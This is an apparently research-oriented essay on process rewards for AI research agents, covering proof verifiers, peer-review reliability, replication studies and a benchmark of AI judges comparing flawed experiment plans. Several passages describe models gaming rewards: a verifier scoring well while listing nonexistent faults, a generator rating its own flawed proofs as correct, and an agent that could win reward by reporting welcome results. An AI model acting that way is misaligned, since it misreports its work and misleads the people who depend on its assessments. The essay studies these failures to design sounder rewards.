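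Outcome training raised language models from poor to near-perfect scores on some competitions within a year, but it didn't teach them to check reasoning. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 19,200 problems, rewarding correct final answers. The share of problems it solved rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the share of proofs in which it marked every step correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. It did slightly worse than before on four other tests of checking.

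### Step labels that need the answer

Hiring experts to label steps is slow and expensive, so many developers get step labels from final answers instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, which earlier projects called Math-Shepherd and MiPS had used. The solver stops after a given step and finishes the problem several times from there. The label for that step is

label = (continuations that reach the known answer) / (continuations sampled)

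If six of eight continuations end in the right answer, the step gets 0.75. This label estimates the solver's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step that the solver usually notices and corrects will score well, while a valid step towards a difficult proof may score badly. Pandit and colleagues make the same criticism of step scorers in general. Outside mathematics, developers also use the eventual outcome to estimate whether an agent's action was correct.

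A process reward built this way is an outcome reward spread over the steps, so it cannot be computed when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a developer restarted the honesty experiment eight times from the point where the agent chose its 500 questions. Each continuation would end in a claim about whether the extra training makes the model lie less, and the developer would have no known answer to compare the claims with. The developer could reward agreement among the claims, but that would favor whatever conclusion the agent already tends to reach.

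Labels that compare a step with a standard of validity don't have this problem. Lightman's human labels do this, although the answer key helped to choose what people labelled. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get such labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing the checker's response. Lean finds the first step that fails, and a second model discards cases where only the formal syntax was wrong. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs with no human annotation. A small verifier trained on them beat one trained on Lightman's labels on four of five benchmarks.

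Even these labels contain many mistakes. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-read 60 steps that the pipeline had labelled mathematical errors, it judged 26 of them sound. And no equivalent of Lean exists for deciding whether an experiment supports a claim.

### Training a model to write and check proofs

DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is the clearest case of a process reward working without final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) abandoned final answers as the reward because a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic and because many theorems have no numerical answer. They also found that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

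They started by building a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. They then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, its reward was

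score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it also kept to the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. To fix this, the team had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to do the same, checking whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. The rise may overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier awarded these grades and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it.

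Next they trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. At first, if they asked it to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment)

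A generator scores 0.24 if it submits a worthless proof, rates it as worthless and gives a well-founded explanation. It scores 0 if it rates the same proof as perfect, and 1 if it submits a perfect proof and rates it as perfect. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples to keep up. The team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used majority votes by the meta-verifier to decide whether each reported fault was real. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no fault was confirmed, it got 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement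 but give no figure.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, where the best human scored 90.

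This matters for research whose conclusions nobody can check, because no one supplied the right answer at any stage of training. But the generator and the verifier share weights, so they could share blind spots. The team needed mathematicians at the beginning to set a standard on which mathematicians mostly agree, and at the end to show that the proofs were valid.

### How well models find the faulty step

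Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify, a benchmark that tests verifiers on difficult proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error, or used a result without proper justification. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

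The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 did best, scoring 86.5% on individual steps and 89.7% on whole proofs. When it had to name the first faulty step, it scored 70.6%, and most other verifiers did much worse. A verifier can therefore reject a bad proof but point to the wrong fault, which is the problem the meta-verifier was meant to solve.

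Specialised step scorers did badly. The best reached 66.8% on whole proofs. One scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first error but 37.3 on the same task here. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that step scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

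Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's figure. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 on Hard2Verify, the models scored between 81.0% and 86.0% on whole proofs. The instructions differed from those in the original test, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

Smaller models come fairly close to frontier models at checking proofs if they have good instructions. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for the best, but the smaller models were much more likely to change their verdict when asked again. They typically either repeated the proof's bad reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and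 failed to mark the gap. One successful prompt used the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Making 12 such calls and accepting a proof when at least 8 approved it raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

Stricter instructions could also make verifiers worse. A prompt that demanded step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier working step by step may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent inconsistency.

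Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an agent expand every step of a proof and list what the step took from the proof itself and from outside. The agent could approve a step only if each outside result had a proof or a precise citation. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all 10 invalid ones but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler, less strict version that read one sentence at a time rejected two valid proofs and accepted one invalid one, so both judged 18 of the 21 correctly.

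The agent's wrong rejections came from unstated conventions. In one proof, a condition on a matrix technically allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would have made a later division invalid, but experts in the field assume that the entries are positive. The sample is tiny, and the proofs may have been in training data. Sun suspects they were in the training data of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which classified all 21 correctly when given a one-line request to look for flaws.

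In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and the argument between them. A model then checks one block at a time, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but it was easier to see when the model checked the block alone.

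On Hard2Verify, their block method found about 90% of the faulty steps, roughly the same as a model reading the whole proof, and raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. They also collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' writers had later acknowledged. On these papers, both methods missed around 40% of the known errors after eight passes. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been genuine. These tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. With the stronger GPT-5.5, on 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed, the block method found 66% of the errors in one pass and 71% with repeated passes. About three-quarters of its objections in the single pass were right.

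### Proof and evidence

A proof with true premises and valid steps guarantees its conclusion, while a faultless experiment only makes its conclusion more likely. In the invented example, 80% of sound studies and 40% of unsound ones reach true conclusions. If a judge is right about soundness 90% of the time, 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 76% of the studies they pass have true conclusions. If the sound studies were valid proofs, the figure would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 94%. With a perfect judge, the share of true conclusions would be 100% for proofs but only 80% for studies.

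A theorem may be true even if its proof is flawed. In one of the papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, a mathematician corrected a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged. In another, a mathematician found that the proof of a lemma failed and no longer knew whether the main result was true. A judge would have been right to reject the proof in both cases.

Proofs also suit local checking better than experiments do, because nothing outside a valid proof can make it invalid. An experiment's result can mean something different if the agent left out a step, such as counting refusals in the honesty experiment.

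Expert marks for validity, checks on a judge's objections and the division of an argument into blocks could all be used in empirical work, since none of them requires a known answer. Barkallah and colleagues expect the blocks to be useful in the empirical sciences but have tested them only on proofs. In the honesty experiment, one block would hold everything a judge can check in the files, and the next would rely on the premise that a model that lies less on these questions will lie less to the public. The company would have to state that premise openly, though it would be no easier to check.

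## How well do human reviewers judge method, and does good method predict true results?

Journals, conferences and funding bodies judged method long before AI developers took up the idea. They ask experts whether a study supports its claim, and the experts almost never repeat the study before answering. Several groups have measured how well this works. Their results help replace the earlier example's invented numbers for how accurately a judge tells sound work from unsound and how much more often sound work reaches true conclusions.

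### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

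Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. This gives a kappa of about 0.35, where 0 is chance. It slightly overstates agreement, because 118 papers that their writers withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

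When the organisers asked committee members about the disagreements, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Some of the other disagreements are more worrying for a process reward, because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. The programme chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw fatal. In two more cases, both committees knew about the flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal.

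Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in a typical score came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share. If these opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers' scores would give a correlation of about 0.75 between committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and influence each other, in which case adding reviewers helps less than it would if they judged independently.

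A NeurIPS score also covers novelty, clarity and importance, so some of this disagreement isn't about method. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring rigour separately. They also found that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Scores had no detectable relation to later citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the 2021 experiment also suggests that strong papers are hard to rank. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common, which is 8% better than chance. It is therefore easier to fail bad studies than to rank good ones.

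Reviewers agree no better when they assess plans. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), reviewers of grant proposals typically agree only modestly, whatever the discipline, funding scheme or country. This limits how closely any other judge can match them. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55 and their errors are independent, the scores of a judge who knew exactly what the committees had in common would correlate with one committee's scores at no more than √0.55, or about 0.74.

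### Reviewers who judge only the method

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical trials, asks its reviewers to set aside novelty and importance and rate each trial's risk of bias. Its first tool for this covered six areas, including these:

- sequence generation, or whether the trial assigned patients to groups at random
- allocation concealment, or whether the people enrolling patients could foresee which group the next one would join
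- blinding, or whether patients, staff and the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment
- selective reporting, or whether the researchers left out some of the outcomes they had measured

This is close to a rubric for method. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested it on 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. They trained six people, who worked in pairs to rate the trials without knowing the Cochrane reviewers' decisions.

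| Area | Agreement within the panel (kappa) | Agreement between the panel and Cochrane's reviewers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Blinding of patients and staff | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete data | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Overall risk of bias | 0.55 | 0.02 |

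Cochrane's reviewers and the panel agreed well on whether the assignment was random, which a reader can usually settle from one sentence in the trial report. They agreed on the overall rating no more than would be expected by chance. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk and the panel rated 31. This is probably partly because the scoring rule puts a whole trial at high risk if any one area is, so small disagreements about single areas become large ones about the trial.

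The panel's members agreed with each other much better, but they had practised together on ten trials and followed their own detailed decision rules. Many of the Cochrane reviews also left unclear which of a trial's outcomes the rating applied to. So a detailed rubric can make judges consistent without making them right. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about conferences, where two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly.

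Cochrane has since replaced the tool with a version in which raters answer specific questions in five areas and an algorithm turns their answers into a rating. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people apply the new version independently to the same trials, and agreement was still low.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how often reviewers find real faults, which agreement between reviewers doesn't show. They planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. Training made little difference. Reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often, which is also where the Cochrane raters agreed most.

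One such question in the honesty experiment is whether the control copy got the same training. A judge of an AI agent can check the logs, while a human reviewer of a journal article has to rely on what the researchers wrote. Some of the disagreement among Cochrane raters comes from trial reports that leave out what happened, and a complete record would remove that part of it.

### How results affect the judgement of method

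Reviewers usually read the results before they judge the method, and this changes their judgement. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal, mostly behaviourists, to referee a manuscript about the effects of reward, a subject on which they held firm views. Every version described the same experimental procedure, but the results supported the reviewers' views in some versions, contradicted them in others, and were mixed or missing in the rest. Reviewers rated the method at about 4.2 out of 6 when the results agreed with their views and about 2.4 when they didn't. They also agreed poorly with each other.

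In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson, Warme and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. They invented a trial comparing two ways of giving antibiotics around surgery and wrote two versions. In one, the new approach worked better, and in the other there was no difference. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same planted errors.

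| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the method, out of 10 | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Planted errors found, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Reviewers looked harder for faults when they were less pleased with the result. Even then, each found less than one planted error on average.

If AI judges have the same bias, a process reward will partly reward welcome results. An agent doing the honesty experiment could get a higher reward by reporting that the extra training works, even if its controls were no better than those of an agent that found no effect. This is worse than a noisy outcome reward, because the judge rewards welcome conclusions without knowing whether they are true. A developer can avoid part of the problem by having the judge mark the plan and code before it sees any results.

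### Registered Reports

Some journals have tried removing the results before review. Researchers submit a finished study, and the editor sends reviewers only the question, the design and the analysis plan. But the researchers already know what they found, and may have chosen which studies to submit and which analyses to describe.

Registered Reports, which the neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, go further by moving the main review to before the data exist. At stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for a bigger sample or a better control while such changes are still possible. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results.

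The researchers then run the study. At stage 2, reviewers check that they followed the plan, that any quality checks they promised came out as required, and that the conclusions follow from the data. They can't reject the paper because the hypothesis turned out to be false. Researchers may add analyses they hadn't planned, but must label them as such. (Preregistration, in which researchers record a plan but get no promise of publication, is a weaker commitment.)

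This format is the closest human equivalent of rewarding method alone. Scientists are rewarded largely through publication, and here the publication decision comes before anyone knows the result. Reviewers assess the plan in stage 1, then the execution and inference in stage 2. For the honesty experiment, a stage 1 judge would read the agent's design, including the 500 questions, and decide most of the reward before training began. That judge might ask the agent to count refusals as well as lies.

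The promise also addresses the problem that many results never appear, which good review can't solve. Weech (2026), in *Research-grade AI*, reports on more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists recorded in a public registry of trials. Eight to nine years later, researchers could trace only 42% of them to publicly available results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

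Better method alone can't explain such a large difference, and some of it must come from who chose the format and why. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them. Among the 30 with original questions, 50% had positive results, which is still far below 96%. But researchers may choose Registered Reports when they expect a null result, because a promise of publication helps most then. Others may use ordinary journals for hypotheses they are already fairly sure of. A lower share of positive results also isn't better in itself, because nobody knows how many of the hypotheses were true.

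Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports*, recruited 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers on 19 criteria, and tried to hide which format each paper had used. On a difference scale from −4 to +4, Registered Reports scored 0.99 higher for rigour of method, 0.97 higher for rigour of analysis and 0.66 higher for overall quality.

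These scores are open to the same kind of objection. Scientists who tried a demanding new format early may have been more careful to begin with, and hiding the format from reviewers can't have worked perfectly, because a Registered Report often refers to its approved plan. But reviewers tend to mark method down when results are negative, and Registered Reports have more negative results. That bias would have lowered their scores, so the real improvement in method could be larger than the measured one.

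### Flawed trials and exaggerated effects

Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether bad method leads to wrong results. A meta-analysis pools the trials of one treatment, and some of those trials will have a particular safeguard while others lack it. Each trial reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so lower is better for the treatment. Researchers can then calculate

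ratio of odds ratios = (odds ratio in trials without the safeguard) / (odds ratio in trials with it)

A value below 1 means the trials without the safeguard made the treatment look better. For example, odds ratios of 0.72 without concealment and 0.80 with it would give a ratio of 0.90, an exaggeration of 10%.

Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, compared the results of 250 trials in 33 meta-analyses according to the trials' methods. Trials with inadequate allocation concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, those with unclear concealment by 30%, and those without double blinding by 17%. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates*, combined data on 1,973 trials and found less exaggeration, 7% for poor or unclear concealment and 13% for a lack of double blinding. When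 the outcome depended on somebody's judgement, such as pain or wound healing, the exaggeration rose to 15% for concealment and 22% for blinding.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), then found almost no effect of blinding across 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. When patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio for trials that didn't blind them was 0.91, but the plausible range ran from 0.61 to 1.34. When the people measuring a subjective outcome weren't blinded, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.19). The researchers say blinding may matter less than people think, or their comparison may have been too imprecise or confounded to show the effect.

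Trials without blinding also differ from blinded ones in size, funding and type of patient. Misclassifying trials makes real differences look smaller. If raters put 20% of trials in the wrong group and the two groups are equal in size, the measured difference is only 60% of the true one. The Cochrane ratings suggest that raters often disagree about blinding.

*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Because the trial, patients and treatment were the same, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between different trials that the lack of blinding itself caused the error. The result doesn't contradict MetaBLIND outright, since trials with two sets of assessors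 are unusual and researchers may run them where they expect bias.

### Repeating the social sciences

In the social sciences, the best evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme in which 865 researchers examined claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it in the hope of finding a quick way to rate how much people should trust a finding. Three papers in *Nature*, each testing something different, reported the main results in April 2026.

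The first test was reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. The organisers' summary, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026), reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The team tested 143 papers and got approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same result for 54%. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%. When the team had to rebuild the data from public sources, they were 38% and 11%. Sharing files doesn't make a claim true, but this is the clearest case in SCORE where something a judge can see predicts how well a paper holds up.

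The second test was robustness. The team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who decided for themselves how to answer the original question. Of these analyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the paper, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% gave an effect of nearly the same size. Experts can make different choices that all look reasonable and get different answers, so a study can pass every check of its method even if an equally defensible analysis would have reached another conclusion.

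The third test was replication, or asking the same question with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They used large samples, worked from the original materials where they could, and had other researchers review their plans in advance. Of the papers, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

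The success rate depends on how success is defined. It ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 measures that Tyner and colleagues applied. They also caution that one failure to replicate doesn't show that the original claim was wrong. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim either, because both studies can use the same bad measure. The five repeats of the honesty experiment, for example, all use the same 500 questions.

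Published claims fail to replicate partly because journals and researchers select them for being positive. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues found that 89.6% of claims were statistically significant. If about nine in ten published claims are positive and half of those replicate, about 45% of tested hypotheses would have solid support, which is close to the 44% in Registered Reports. The two samples are quite different, so the match may be partly luck.

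### Sound studies of unlikely ideas

Selection can also produce false conclusions even when every study is sound. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If sound studies detect 80% of the true effects and report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses, they produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so only 64% of positive conclusions are true. If unsound studies detect just as many true effects but report an effect for 30% of the false hypotheses, because the researchers try several analyses and keep the best, only 23% of positive conclusions are true.

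| | 10% of hypotheses are true | 50% of hypotheses are true |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions that are true, sound studies | 64% | 94% |
| Positive conclusions that are true, unsound studies | 23% | 73% |
| Gap | 41 points | 21 points |

The chance that a sound study is right depends heavily on how plausible its hypothesis was, which a judge of method doesn't assess. Method makes a bigger difference when hypotheses are unlikely to be true, because most positive results from careless studies are then false. This applies to an agent that can easily test hundreds of ideas to find one that works, since most of those ideas are unlikely to be true.

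### What predicts replication

Tyner and colleagues didn't analyse which features of method predicted successful replication. They reported some comparisons, but these were uninformative. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the samples were small and the differences could easily be due to chance. Publication year had no significant effect, and claims tested with newly collected data replicated about as often as claims tested with existing data.

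*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues on another SCORE team, compared the three tests with other possible signs of credibility. Ignoring direction, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.08. The three tests were also only loosely related to each other. According to the Center for Open Science, this makes a broadly applicable shortcut to judging credibility unlikely.

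People do somewhat better when they can use everything in a paper. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared markets, where people traded on whether each claim would replicate, with small groups, who discussed a claim and then gave their estimates. Tested against 37 replications, both methods had an AUC of 0.76, meaning they would rank a randomly chosen claim that replicated above one that didn't 76% of the time. Markets classified 73% of claims correctly and groups 68%. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found weaker results, with a correlation of 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for a survey. They think replications are far more informative than either.

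Machines did worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues, in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three systems for SCORE, and none could tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. In a later public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median AUC of the entries rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second.

None of these forecasts was based on method alone, because forecasters also saw the results, which may carry much of the information. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) reported repeats of 100 psychology studies and found that the strength of the original evidence was among the best predictors of replication. Of the 32 studies with a p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no effect) below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 18% of the 11 studies with a p-value above 0.04. A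 reviewer reading only the plan could predict some of this from the sample size, but not all.

Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study that used a model to estimate each of more than 14,100 psychology papers' chance of replicating from its text. The estimates were related to the research methods but not to the prestige of the university. This is encouraging, but the estimates are a model's predictions and mostly not the results of actual replications.

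The paper that made the strongest claim that good method leads to replicable findings has been retracted. Protzko and colleagues (2023) repeated 16 studies that had used large samples, preregistration, confirmatory tests and openness about methods. The magazine Spiegeloog reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, with effects 97% of their original size. The journal retracted the paper partly because the researchers had not preregistered the main analysis, although the paper said they had. The individual studies may still have been sound, but the headline comparison is now weak evidence.

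### What this means for the second condition

A process reward works only if sound steps make a true conclusion more likely. If half of all studies have some sign of quality and half of all studies replicate, the correlation between the two equals the gap in replication rates between studies with the sign and studies without it. With a correlation of 0.08, 54% of the studies with the sign would replicate, compared with 46% of the others. This is close to the pessimistic case in the earlier example, where the gap was 10 points and judging the method hardly helped. With a correlation of 0.23, the median for forecasts by people and machines in SCORE, a little over 61% of the more promising half of studies would replicate, compared with 50% of all studies.

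The true correlation between soundness and truth is probably higher than these numbers. Reviewers had rejected many of the worst studies before SCORE sampled the literature, which narrowed the range of quality and so lowered the correlation. Random error in the ratings and replications lowered it further. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be half the true one. But a developer who trains agents on a judge's marks has to use those marks, noise included.

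Correlations across published papers also don't show what would happen if researchers were rewarded differently. Experiments and comparisons that change one thing are more useful for that. Hiding the treatment from assessors removed a 36% exaggeration, and promising publication in advance was associated with a fall in positive results from 96% to 44%, though selection may explain part of this. Both changes address a known source of error. Raters also agree more about specific safeguards such as randomisation than about overall quality, so there is some evidence that a rubric made of these safeguards would be applied consistently and would favour true results.

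In the honesty experiment, a model that decides which answers are lies is like an unblinded assessor if it knows which copy gave each answer. Removing the labels that identify the copies takes little work, and a judge can check the code to see whether the agent did it.

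## How well do AI judges tell a sound experiment from a flawed one?

An agent in training can produce far more studies than experts have time to read, so a developer who rewards method will usually have a language model do the judging. Human reviewers are not very reliable judges of method. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found fewer than a third of the errors planted in one paper, and other reviewers marked a method down when they disliked the results. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence of results by showing the judge only plans. The judge reads two plans for the same machine learning experiment and is asked to choose the sounder one.

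### Building the pairs

The researchers started with papers that leading machine learning conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. For each experiment, a model listed what the paper states about the data, controls, tuning and measurements, and marked any missing details as unspecified. It then turned these facts into a proposal, typically of about 1,050 words. Finally, it planned one flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to include it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, and every edit changed less than 10%.

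Further model calls checked each pair and rejected it if the edit happened to match another experiment in the same paper, if a single experiment could satisfy both versions, if nobody could spot the flaw without the original paper, or if odd wording revealed which version was edited. The researchers also removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. The answer key labels the original design as better than the edited one, but the original may still have flaws.

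The flaws fall into eight types. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of them and data leakage 2.8%. Six of the types could appear like this in the plan for the honesty experiment:

| Type of flaw | What the edited plan might say |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The control copy gets no extra training, so any difference could come from the amount of training instead of its content |
| Blocked mechanism | The agent asks the questions without any pressure to answer falsely, so neither copy has a reason to lie |
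| Measurement mismatch | The agent counts how often each copy admits a mistake, but claims a result about lying |
| Unfair comparison | The agent tries ten training settings for the changed copy and one for the control |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The agent calculates error bars as if the five runs were independent, but all five use the same random seed |
| Data leakage | The agent chooses the training settings by their scores on the 500 test questions |

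The other two types are degenerate comparisons and circular evaluation.

People with graduate training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which contained the planted flaw, then read a description of the flaw and decided whether it was real and made the design clearly worse. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a plausible range of 81% to 91%.

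Only one person checked each pair, and in 46 of the 166 accepted pairs that person had preferred the flawed design until they read the description. The description may have helped them see a real fault, or it may have led them to believe in one that wasn't there. In most of the pairs they didn't accept, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that the change clearly made the method worse. Many choices in experimental design are unclear in this way, even to people who know the field.

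### Choosing between two designs

Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. A judge that always chose the first design would be right in half of the single presentations but scores zero under this rule. Random guessing scores 25%. A judge that consistently used an irrelevant criterion, such as picking the longer plan, could still score about 50%, so a score above 25% is only weak evidence of skill.

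The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, picked the original in both orders for about 78 to 79% of the pairs. Counting each presentation separately, they were right 86 to 88% of the time. Fable 5 refused to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. If 14% of the pairs have no right answer, a perfect judge that picked the original in half of them would score 93%, so some of the shortfall from 100% is probably due to flaws in the benchmark.

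Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, picked the sound design in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. For 871 pairs, it was right in exactly one order. To check whether these right answers were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the reasoning behind each one with the description of the planted flaw. In 801 cases (92%), Opus 4.6 had named the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

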